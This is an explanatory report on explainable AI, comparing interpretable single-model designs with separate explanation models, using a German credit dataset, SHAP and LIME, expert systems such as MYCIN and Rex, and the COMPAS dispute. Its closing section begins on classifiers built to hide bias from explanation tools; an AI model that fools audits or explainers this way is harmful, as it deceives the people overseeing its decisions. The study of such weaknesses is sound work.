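# Separating explanation models from prediction models: whether one system can be both accurate and explicable

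## One model or two: the choice and the terms needed to compare them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to give people reasons for the outputs of computer models. A *prediction model* is the system whose output someone will act on, such as a credit score, a diagnosis, or an answer to a question. Many accurate prediction models are too large or complex for a person to follow, which leaves designers with two broad options. They can build the prediction model from parts that people can read, so that its workings serve as the explanation. Or they can leave it opaque and add an *explanation model*, a second model or process that states reasons for the output. Designers faced this choice with the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned with rules supplied by specialists, and they face it again with the language models of 2026.

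### A refused loan

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used a public set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, to predict which applicants were bad credit risks. They treated anyone with a predicted risk above 25% as refused. The forest predicted a 70% risk for one applicant.

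That applicant would want to know why, and a random forest outputs only a number. So the researchers ran SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features by averaging each feature's effect over all combinations of the others. They then gave the three highest-scoring features and the applicant's details to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote a letter. According to the letter, the main factor was the loan's 48-month term (approved applicants averaged about 18 months), followed by the low balance in the checking account. The credit history counted in the applicant's favour.

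Suppose the bank had used a scorecard instead. A loan of more than 36 months adds three points, a checking balance under 200 marks adds two, and a good credit history subtracts one. The bank refuses anyone with three points or more. Our applicant has 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 points, and the bank explains the refusal by showing this sum.

Write x for the application and y for the decision. The scorecard works like this:

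x → c → y

Here c stands for a set of readable variables, in this case the three entries and their points. This is a *single-model design*: the prediction runs through c, so c is the explanation. The forest and its letter make up a *decoupled design*:

y = f(x), with the explanation coming from a separate process e

The two processes may share information, but f computes its answer without e. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for telling the designs apart. In a single-model design, the readable parts are part of the computation, so changing them changes the output. If a clerk removes the two points for the checking balance from the scorecard, the total drops to two and the loan is approved, whereas deleting the sentence about the balance from the letter doesn't change the refusal.

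Some systems pass this test only in part. When c leaves out too much of the information needed to predict y, a designer can add a side channel z of unlabelled numbers, so that y depends on both c and z. This may restore accuracy, but nobody can interpret the part of the decision that depends on z. Several versions of the *concept bottleneck*, a layer of named variables through which a prediction must pass, have such a channel. The step from x to c can also be unexplained. For example, a network might take a chest scan as input and pass the finding "fluid present" to a simple diagnostic rule. We can then see how the diagnosis follows from the finding, but not how the network derived the finding from the scan.

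For these reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified. Their example is attention weights, which set how much a language network draws on each word of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until several studies cast doubt on that view.

### What the explainer may see

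In a decoupled design, much depends on the information about f available to e, which includes at least f's inputs and outputs. With these, e can run altered applications through f and compare the outputs. This is enough for the general form of SHAP and for fitting a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates f. But very different computations can produce the same outputs, so comparing outputs may not reveal how f computed them.

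Some prediction models also record their reasoning steps. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes how expert systems kept a trace of the rules they had applied and traditionally gave a pruned or reworded version of that trace as the explanation.

The explanation model e may instead have access to internal activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. But Gao and colleagues point out that a probe, a small classifier that looks for a concept in the activations, can find information that the network never uses, and that tools for splitting activations into readable features reproduce them only approximately. Researchers get better evidence by altering an activation and measuring how the output changes, but the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of a whole decision.

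The language model in the loan case had even less to work from. It had no access to the forest, only to the applicant's data, the predicted risk and three SHAP scores. Its letter is therefore a secondhand explanation, based on scores that are themselves an explanation of the forest's prediction.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and output agreement

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. *Output agreement* is the share of cases in which the explanation model and the prediction model give the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call it by its common name, "fidelity", but that term is easy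 to confuse with faithfulness.

An explanation can have high output agreement and plausibility without being faithful. For example, a hypothetical lender's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes. In the lender's files, those applicants happen to be the only ones who asked for loans of more than 36 months. An explanation model with the single rule "refuse loans over 36 months" therefore matches every decision on file, so output agreement is 100%. The reason sounds sensible, so plausibility is high. But the lender's model did not use loan length, and an applicant who reapplies for a shorter loan will be refused again. This matters in practice because US law requires lenders to give reasons partly to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) observes that without faithfulness, a lender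 could disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

True reasons can also sound wrong. In the German data, a "critical" credit history or the lack of a checking account could push the forest's prediction in the applicant's favour, according to SHAP. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, never described such cases correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the typical error a *plausible falsehood*, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP scores. Across their four datasets, the two smallest language models presented more than half of all favourable features as reasons for the adverse decision, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with 3%, so a better language model removes most of this error. However, the letters were checked against SHAP rather than the forest itself, so a letter with a perfect score would still repeat whatever SHAP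 gets wrong.

Users can't settle the question by how well they do with an explanation either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes *utility*, the help an explanation gives someone towards a goal, from both faithfulness and plausibility. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would trust the content-word highlights more because they look better, and would make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system computed its answer.

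Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, and they disagree about how. Let s(x) be the model's score in favour of refusal, and R the set of features that the explanation names. Two common measures are:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept), where lower is better

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed), where higher is better

A lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid loan, and tells an applicant with both that the bankruptcy was the reason. This explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone would still lead to refusal. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, as if the bankruptcy had not mattered, because with the bankruptcy removed the lender would still refuse over the unpaid loan. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures, and a third that checks numerical importance scores against actual changes in the output,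 can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the requirement that explanations be accurate. A stated reason can mean "this was enough" or "without this the answer would have been different", and requiring accuracy does not specify which.

A correct explanation of a decision may not help someone act on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) covers more than 20,000 explanations that 20 language models gave for denials with several grounds. An explanation's correctness was almost no guide to whether it gave the applicant a way to reverse the denial, scoring 0.49 at separating useful explanations from useless ones, where 0.5 is chance. For denials with a single ground, the score was 0.93 among the small open models in the study.

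*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports that even the leading reason can change, with the same model and applicant, when the analyst compares the applicant with a different group of credit profiles. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the lending regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender compare an applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore apparently both comply and send the same person different reasons. A claim that an explanation is faithful means little unless the reader knows which test and comparison it relies on.

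### Fitting the world and fitting the model

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two places where errors can enter. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the world. For example, the German forest classified 76% of its test applicants correctly. *Descriptive accuracy*, which they define as how well an interpretation method captures the relationships the model has learned, is close to faithfulness but broader, since it also applies to explanations of a whole model, not just of one output.

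A model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanation vary independently. A lender may have a perfect explanation of a model that predicts poorly. The explanation is still useful, because an applicant whom the model has misjudged needs to see the bad reason behind the decision in order to contest it.

Wick, following earlier work by Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson, distinguishes a *decision explanation*, which covers the steps behind a solution, from a *world explanation*, which covers objects and events themselves, such as how the heart operates. "Why did you refuse me?" calls for the first kind, and "Why are long loans risky?" calls for the second. US lending rules require a decision explanation. If a scoring system used the age of the applicant's car, the lender must disclose "age of automobile" even though the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. According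 to the CFPB, the lender need not describe how or why the factor counted.

Language models easily slip from describing a prediction model to describing the people or things it makes predictions about. One dataset in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues came from a survey of employees in Saudi Arabia, and a model predicted who would leave. The model always counted one to five years of work experience in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the ground that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That may be a fair remark about workers, but it is false as a description of the model.

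In this report, an explanation model is a model that explains another model. Statisticians use the similar term "explanatory model" differently. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) uses it for a model used to test causal hypotheses about the world.

The law has not made the decision explanation easier to produce. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The bureau withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation remain in force, so lenders still owe accurate reasons but have less guidance on how to check them.

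### A written rule and a million weights

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a company cannot explain an automated credit decision merely by handing over the algorithm. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, the customer can demand a description of the procedure actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data went into the decision and how they were used.

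*Declarative knowledge* is knowledge held as statements, rules or formulas that people can read and check without running the model. For example, some lenders have a rule that automatically refuses applicants who are minors. A lawyer can read that rule, compare it with the statute and object to it. A neural network with a million weights might learn to make the same refusals, but its knowledge would not be declarative. The lender could print every weight, and the lawyer would still have no statement to agree or disagree with. To find out how the network treats minors, someone would have to run it on applications from minors or study its internals.

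Writing knowledge as rules does not guarantee that people can follow it. A random forest consists entirely of if-then splits, which could all be written out as rules, but with hundreds of trees nobody could follow them. So knowledge can be more or less declarative, and a larger set of rules is less so. The degree also doesn't depend simply on whether a system uses one model or two. A concept bottleneck may have readable variables and still hold most of its knowledge as weights, while a surrogate can be a short list of rules describing a model that contains no rules.

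### The two questions

The first question is whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. A designer who insists on readable parts has fewer models to choose from, and Murdoch and colleagues warn that the best of those may fit complicated data less well. Gao and colleagues agree that this was long a severe problem for language tasks, but argue that recent designs perform competitively. If they are right, the main argument for leaving the prediction model opaque is much weaker.

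The other question is whether separation reduces faithfulness. A decoupled design is attractive because adding e afterwards does not change the accuracy of f, but nothing forces e to describe f correctly. Some loss is certain, since any explanation shorter than the computation leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of it, asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

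## Rebuilding an explanation after the reasoning is done: the expert-system dispute

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, builders of expert systems disagreed about whether an explanation has to follow the steps that produced the answer. Their programs stored knowledge as written rules, so printing the rules a program had used gave a faithful explanation. Users often found these printouts hard to understand. One group responded by recording the reasons behind the rules, and another built a separate program that constructed a new explanation after the expert system had reached its answer.

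### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. It worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it found the rules whose conclusions concerned identity, then checked whether each rule's conditions held by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the history tree, in which MYCIN recorded its reasoning. Each node was a goal, stored with the rules MYCIN had tried and whether they had succeeded. If a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal underneath. Doctors could move up the tree with the command WHY and down it with HOW.

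In one session, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that it was trying to determine the organism's category, and printed Rule 037. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had also begun outside hospital, there would be "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up Rule 003, which used the category to find the organism's identity:

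question 15 → Rule 037 → category → Rule 003 → identity

The doctor then asked HOW MYCIN knew that the organism was facultative. Rule 027 had assigned a certainty of 0.8 to this conclusion and 0.2 to the conclusion that the organism grows without oxygen. MYCIN answered the same question about the stain with "You said so" and cited question 11.

Nobody had to write MYCIN's explanations in advance. Its rules were built from about 60 basic functions, and each function had an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule, including one that a specialist had just added. In this single-model design, deleting Rule 037 would remove it from both the reasoning and the explanation.

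### Why traces suited engineers better than doctors

MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the project, Edward Shortliffe added it to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a doctor. The project later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

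An engineer looking for a fault needs to see which rule the program applied, but a doctor is more likely to wonder whether the rule is medically sound, and MYCIN had no information about that. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, cites a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN never used this fact in its reasoning, so even a perfect trace would leave it out. Similarly, Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe how MYCIN recommended pairs of drugs against one dangerous bacterium without mentioning that the drugs in each pair reinforce each other.

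Other true reasons were useless to a doctor. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. The faithful explanation of why it checked for alcoholism before steroids could therefore be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. Clancey explains that the certainty figures in rules about causes also mixed the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment, so a doctor who read 0.8 as a probability would be wrong.

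Leaving out steps could fix some of this. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that scored each concept for complexity and importance and skipped the steps that didn't suit the user. Its chain from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones had six intermediate steps. A near-beginner saw only one of them, raised calcium in the blood, and could ask for more detail. The shortened explanation is still a trace, since every step shown comes from the chain the program used.

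Adding the missing medical knowledge to the rules was harder. Clancey found that experts jump from an observation to a diagnosis because the steps between are the same for nearly every patient. Many of those steps also can't be checked. A doctor often works out how a bacterium travelled through the body only after diagnosing the infection, so a program that had to establish the route first would be unable to continue. He concluded that it may be difficult or impossible for one set of rules both to reach diagnoses efficiently and to represent the disease.

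### Recording where the rules came from

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout traced the problem to how people write programs. Programmers need the knowledge that justifies a step only while they are writing the code, and it doesn't appear in the finished program. His solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the expert system and recorded how it did so. He tested the idea on a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis.

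Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe XPLAIN as starting with a network of causal facts about the domain and a set of general principles for solving problems in it. An automatic programmer broke an abstract goal down into more specific ones until it reached basic operations. This produced a tree in which each node was a more specific version of its parent. XPLAIN generated its English explanations from that tree.

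The Explainable Expert Systems framework (EES) developed this approach further. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris gives the example of a principle that a doctor should check whether a patient may be overly sensitive to a drug and adjust the dose. Combining this principle with the fact that a certain condition makes patients sensitive to digitalis produces a step that tests for the condition. A user who asks about the test can see both the principle and the fact.

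Paris works through a full case with the Program Enhancement Advisor, an EES system that suggested improvements to programs written in Lisp. A conventional expert system would contain the bare rule "replace SETQ with SETF", two commands that store a value. EES reached this advice from more general knowledge:

1. The user wants a program that is easier to maintain.
2. A general plan states that to improve a characteristic of a program, the system should apply transformations that improve it.
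3. The domain model defines a transformation as improving maintainability if the new command has a more general use than the old one.
4. SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, whereas SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable", so the replacement qualifies.

EES recorded how it turned plans into specific actions. If no plan matched a goal, it rephrased the goal or split it into parts, and recorded that too.

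*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) shows the resulting explanation, in which the system recommends the replacement and contrasts what the two commands can do. Of the many differences between them in its knowledge base, it selects the one relevant to maintenance. It also defines "generalized variable", because its record of the user's knowledge indicates that the term would be new. Paris acknowledges that some programmers would dispute this advice, and they can do so more easily when they see the reasons for it.

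Developers had to do extra work for all this, writing out principles and definitions before they had a working rule. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) reported that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks like EES, and suggested that the extra work seemed burdensome and irrelevant to the system's main job of reasoning.

### How Rex built a second route

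Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, instead treated explanation as a problem to be solved separately. Their prototype, Rex, left the expert system unchanged. Lacave and Díez and Barzilay and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The expert system solves the problem and passes on a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which of these clues the explainer will receive.
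3. The explainer searches its own knowledge of the domain, which is separate from the expert system's and consists largely of causes and effects. It looks for a chain that leads from the input data to the conclusion that the expert system has already reached.
4. A translator puts this chain into English.

Wick and Thompson called the expert system's own steps the *line of reasoning* and the new chain the *line of explanation*. One of MYCIN's rules can illustrate the difference, although Rex did not explain MYCIN. The rule takes a white blood cell count below 2.5 units as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria. Clancey expanded it by hand into something like the second line here:

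line of reasoning: low white cell count → *E. coli*

line of explanation: low white cell count → weakened immune system → infection by bacteria that normally live in the body → *E. coli*

Clancey was still justifying the rule that MYCIN had used, but a reconstructive explainer has more freedom. If the patient also takes steroids, which weaken the immune system, the explainer could start from the steroids and never mention the white cell count. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, note that one such explainer, Rex, could be set to follow the expert system's trace more or less closely to suit different audiences.

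Barzilay and colleagues objected that Rex had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to explain it. They proposed a compromise and built it into the Security Assistant, which recommended defences for computer systems. A specialist in communication designed a second, simpler description of the domain, and the expert system filled it in as it reasoned. For example, the expert system's "prevent" relation linked five items, including the places where a defence worked and the kinds of damage that disabled it. In the description used for explanations, "prevent" linked only a defence and the damage. The explanation therefore had its own vocabulary but took its content from the expert system's actual reasoning.

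### The dispute over fidelity

Moore and Paris put *fidelity* first in their list of requirements for an explanation facility, meaning something close to faithfulness rather than output agreement. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the explainer has to generate its text from the same knowledge the system used to solve the problem. They rejected text written in advance by a programmer because it may no longer match the system after the system changes. The same objection applies to Rex, because correcting one of the expert system's rules does not correct Rex's separate knowledge.

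Moore and Paris also wanted more than the raw trace. They required explanations to suit the user's knowledge and goals, and wanted the system to offer a different explanation if the first one failed. Paris had written *The line of reasoning versus the line of explanation* (1988) with Wick and Thompson. Both sides agreed that a good explanation may be organised differently from the computation, but they disagreed about whether it may draw on knowledge that the computation never used.

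Wick defended this freedom in 1994, though he didn't discuss Moore and Paris's paper. He pointed out that human experts forget many of the details of how they solved a problem, so when asked to explain, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggested that this may be partly why human explanations are so good. Clancey's experience with physicians supports the first half of the argument. The physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or justified them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

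But this is weak evidence that reconstruction can show how someone reached a decision. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited this account, but it is still a good memory aid. An explanation of how a computer reached its decision can also be helpful but wrong.

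Wick next argues that if an expert system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer can present an easier one that leads to the same solution. Engineers can then choose the reasoning method with less concern for whether users will understand it. The same argument reappears in recent proposals to split a language model's work between a solver and a translator. This approach means that the user will see a method the system did not follow.

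He also argued that reconstructing an explanation can expose mistakes, just as many people have noticed something they had missed while explaining a problem to a colleague. If an expert system learned a rule from experience, trying to justify that rule could reveal exceptions that the learning program overlooked. The system can benefit only if the explanation reaches the part that solves the problem.

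### Wick's three arrangements

Wick described three ways to connect a solver and an explainer, all from a 1993 workshop. In the traditional arrangement, the explainer presents the result after the solver finishes, so the explanation cannot affect the answer.

In a more integrated arrangement, the solver requests explanations while it works, but its overall strategy stays the same. It might check how a hypothesis could have arisen, and assign more confidence to hypotheses that several different methods support. In the most active arrangement, an explanation can change the strategy, for example when a user supplies information that makes the system abandon its approach, or when the system finds a flaw while reconstructing its own reasoning.

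By the test from the previous section, an explanation that the solver uses is part of the computation, because changing it can change the output. It may still be an unfaithful account of the rest of the solver's reasoning. Finding an explanation for a hypothesis justifies extra confidence only if the explainer sometimes fails to find one, since an explainer that could produce a plausible story for any hypothesis would also raise the solver's confidence in wrong hypotheses. Wick presents the benefits of feedback as possibilities and gives no experimental results.

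### What the user learns about the conclusion and the system

Kühn and Birk asked whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user. Their tool, RIETO, explained plans for shaping metal on a lathe without using the planner's trace. They accepted that developers need a trace to check that the planner works correctly, but argued that end users mainly want to know whether the plan is good.

When a user questions a value in the plan, RIETO finds the rules that make recommendations about it and keeps those that apply to the job. It then presents the most specific rule that is consistent with the whole plan. In a sample session, the user asks why the cutting tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO answers that this is the recommended size for cuts with a medium chip section, and can name the textbook the rule came from. If every applicable rule recommends something else, RIETO reports that it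 can't justify the value and lists those rules.

The user therefore gets a second opinion on the plan. It isn't fully independent, because RIETO and the planner share a knowledge base, and a wrong rule could cause errors in both. Kühn and Birk assume that RIETO's preferred solution will usually be better than the planner's, since RIETO can consider more knowledge about one detail at a time, but they don't test this. Rex's separate knowledge would allow a more independent check, but it also makes Rex's explanation less informative about the expert system.

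RIETO's explanations reveal nothing about how the planner works, since the tool can justify a human's plan in exactly the same way. Rex's explanations can reveal more, but only to the extent that they follow the clues from the expert system.

An explanation that meets Moore and Paris's requirement tells the user what the system relied on, even if that was wrong. If a developer gives EES a false principle, EES will derive bad advice from it and cite the same principle as the reason. A specialist may spot the error, but a novice may find the explanation convincing.

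Suppose an expert system has MYCIN's rule about white blood cells but no rule about steroids, and an engineer has mistyped the threshold as 25 instead of 2.5. A patient with meningitis has a normal count of 7 and takes steroids. The system concludes that *E. coli* may be the cause, but only because of the typing error. A trace would show the condition "less than 25", which a doctor would recognise as absurd. A reconstructive explainer could point to the steroids instead. The doctor would correctly learn that *E. coli* is a reasonable suspect, but would wrongly believe that the system had used the steroids in its reasoning and would have answered differently without them.

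The next patient has a normal count, takes no steroids and has no other risk factor. The system again gives *E. coli* as a suspected cause. The explainer may find no line of reasoning that supports this conclusion. That would expose the error, as Wick hoped, provided the explainer reports its failure instead of giving a weaker explanation.

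## Fitting a second model to a black box's behaviour

Explainers for expert systems could draw on written rules or on clues about the program's reasoning. Many later prediction models provide neither. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term *black box* both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. People outside can still observe which outputs a black box gives for which inputs. A surrogate method turns these observations into an explanation:

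1. Choose a set of inputs, either real records or artificial variations on one record.
2. Run the black box f on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a simple model g, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, to those outputs. The target is what f predicted, not what actually happened.
4. Read g, and present its rules or weights as the explanation of f.

A *global* surrogate imitates f on all inputs, and a *local* one imitates it only near a single case.

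### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a local surrogate. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, it deletes random words, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It looks for the g that minimises

L + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy of the document x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain. The bracket contains the difference between the classifier's output for that copy and the surrogate's. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, so errors on close copies count most, and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks. The sum runs over all the copies. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, LIME limits the number of words that g may use.

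SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimates a quantity from game theory called the Shapley value. Feature i receives the score

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this applicant's values and the others vary. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is added to S. The first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

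For example, suppose a model uses only the loan term and the checking balance, and predicts an average risk of 30%. With this applicant's loan term fixed, the average is 50%. With only the balance fixed, it is 40%, and with both fixed it is 70%. The loan term adds 20 points if it is fixed first and 30 if it is fixed second, so its score is the average, 25. The balance adds 10 or 20 points, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 40 points, the difference between the average risk and this applicant's.

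Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They proved that only Shapley values combine it with two other conditions: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the copies are weighted in a particular way, so SHAP can be seen as a surrogate method too. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP usually works from a sample of them. It also commonly treats features as independent and fills in the varying ones with values from other records, even when the combination makes little sense.

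### Right verdicts, wrong reason

A hypothetical lender's black box refuses everyone in postcode group A and ignores income. An analyst fits a surrogate to 1,000 past decisions and gets the rule "refuse applicants with low incomes".

| Applicants | Number | Black box (postcode only) | Surrogate (income only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, group A | 285 | refuse | refuse |
| High income, group B | 665 | approve | approve |
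| Low income, group B | 30 | approve | refuse |
| High income, group A | 20 | refuse | approve |

The two models agree on 285 + 665 = 950 applicants, or 95% of them. Yet the stated reason is wrong in all 1,000 cases, because income never affected the black box's decision. As with the earlier rule about loan length, a poorer applicant from group A who acted on the stated reason would be refused again.

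Anyone who can query the black box can find this error by changing an applicant's income, leaving the postcode alone, and seeing that the verdict stays the same. The surrogate went wrong because the analyst fitted it to real applicants, among whom income and postcode nearly always go together. LIME and the common form of SHAP vary the features separately, so both would correctly attribute the verdict to the postcode here, but they have to run the black box on combinations of features that may never occur among real applicants.

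### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, the owner could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. A user who can't tell which cases are wrong has no basis for trusting any particular explanation, or the black box itself. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) similarly warn in *The Price of Interpretability* that a global surrogate can be almost as accurate as the original and still behave very differently on some inputs.

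Some researchers build surrogates that must compute exactly the same function as the original. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) discusses one kind, "born-again trees", and notes that the difficulty of building them depends strongly on the types of model involved. Designers can make the task easier by requiring an exact match only in a limited region, or only in regions that contain data. A readable tree that matched everywhere would support Rudin's argument, since the owner could use the tree instead of the original.

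A very close copy may also be too long to read. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, but half of them had 128 terms or more. An analyst's 42-term surrogate reproduced 95.9%, but even 42 terms are far more than a refused applicant or a busy doctor would want.

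The claim that users can't tell where an explanation is wrong is only partly true, because the lender in the example can run both models on every applicant and immediately find the 50 disagreements. But this comparison can't reveal that the reasons given for the other 950 are also wrong. Rudin considers this the more important problem, because a surrogate can give nearly the same outputs as the black box while using completely different features. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

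She also objects to explanations that are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that a classifier used. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they can't explain why the classifier would choose either label.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a completely faithful explanation would usually have to be the whole model, so they aim only for one that is accurate near the case in question. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a slightly smaller loan would have changed the decision. But Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found that local surrogates can be least accurate where they are most needed. He fitted them around 50 points at which a small neural network was almost undecided. The average squared error was 0.109 close to those points,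 compared with 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test inputs lay close by, so the overall average hid the problem. Burger chose these points to be difficult, but a small change also matters most to applicants near the pass mark.

Rudin advises using a readable model from the start. This advice depends on her claim that such models are usually just as accurate as black boxes on data like credit records.

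### The COMPAS dispute

US courts use a score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The company behind it keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to scores from Broward County, Florida. Race affected the surrogate's output even after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

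Rudin replies that the surrogate's use of race does not show that COMPAS uses it. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data. A surrogate could therefore predict the scores fairly well from race even if the real formula contained only age and criminal history.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. The company's documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several questionnaire scores. If so, the lowest score at each age should fall on a straight line, because people with no criminal history and the safest answers would differ only in age. Instead, the lowest scores formed a curve, falling by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, 0.032 up to age 50, and 0.021 after that. A linear surrogate can't reproduce this curve and may attribute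 part of the resulting error to race. After subtracting the curved effect of age, the researchers found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

Their reconstruction is also uncertain. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. So they gave good reasons to doubt ProPublica's inference, but did not prove that COMPAS ignores race. Changing one feature of a defendant's record at a time would help to settle whether it does, but outsiders cannot submit altered records to COMPAS.

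Outsiders can't replace COMPAS with a readable model, so without a surrogate they may be unable to audit it at all. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, propose a method that needs only existing scores and outcomes. They train one transparent model to imitate the black box's scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then compare the two. If the first model assigned more risk to young defendants than the second, for example, the score might be overstating their risk. They applied the method to COMPAS, the lender Lending Club and two sets of police data.

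Tan and colleagues also devised a statistical test for missing features, which indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one key input to COMPAS. A surrogate fitted to those data may therefore use age or race as a stand-in for the missing inputs. An audit of this kind can still show that a group's scores are higher than its outcomes justify, which may be enough to challenge a system even if nobody can identify the inputs responsible.

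### Classifiers built to hide bias

LIME and SHAP avoid the income and postcode error by creating artificial records, many of which don't resemble real ones. Burger ran LIME on US census data, and an anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's artificial records as unusual, compared with 10% of real ones. In another test, he varied five numerical features at random and found that 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses.

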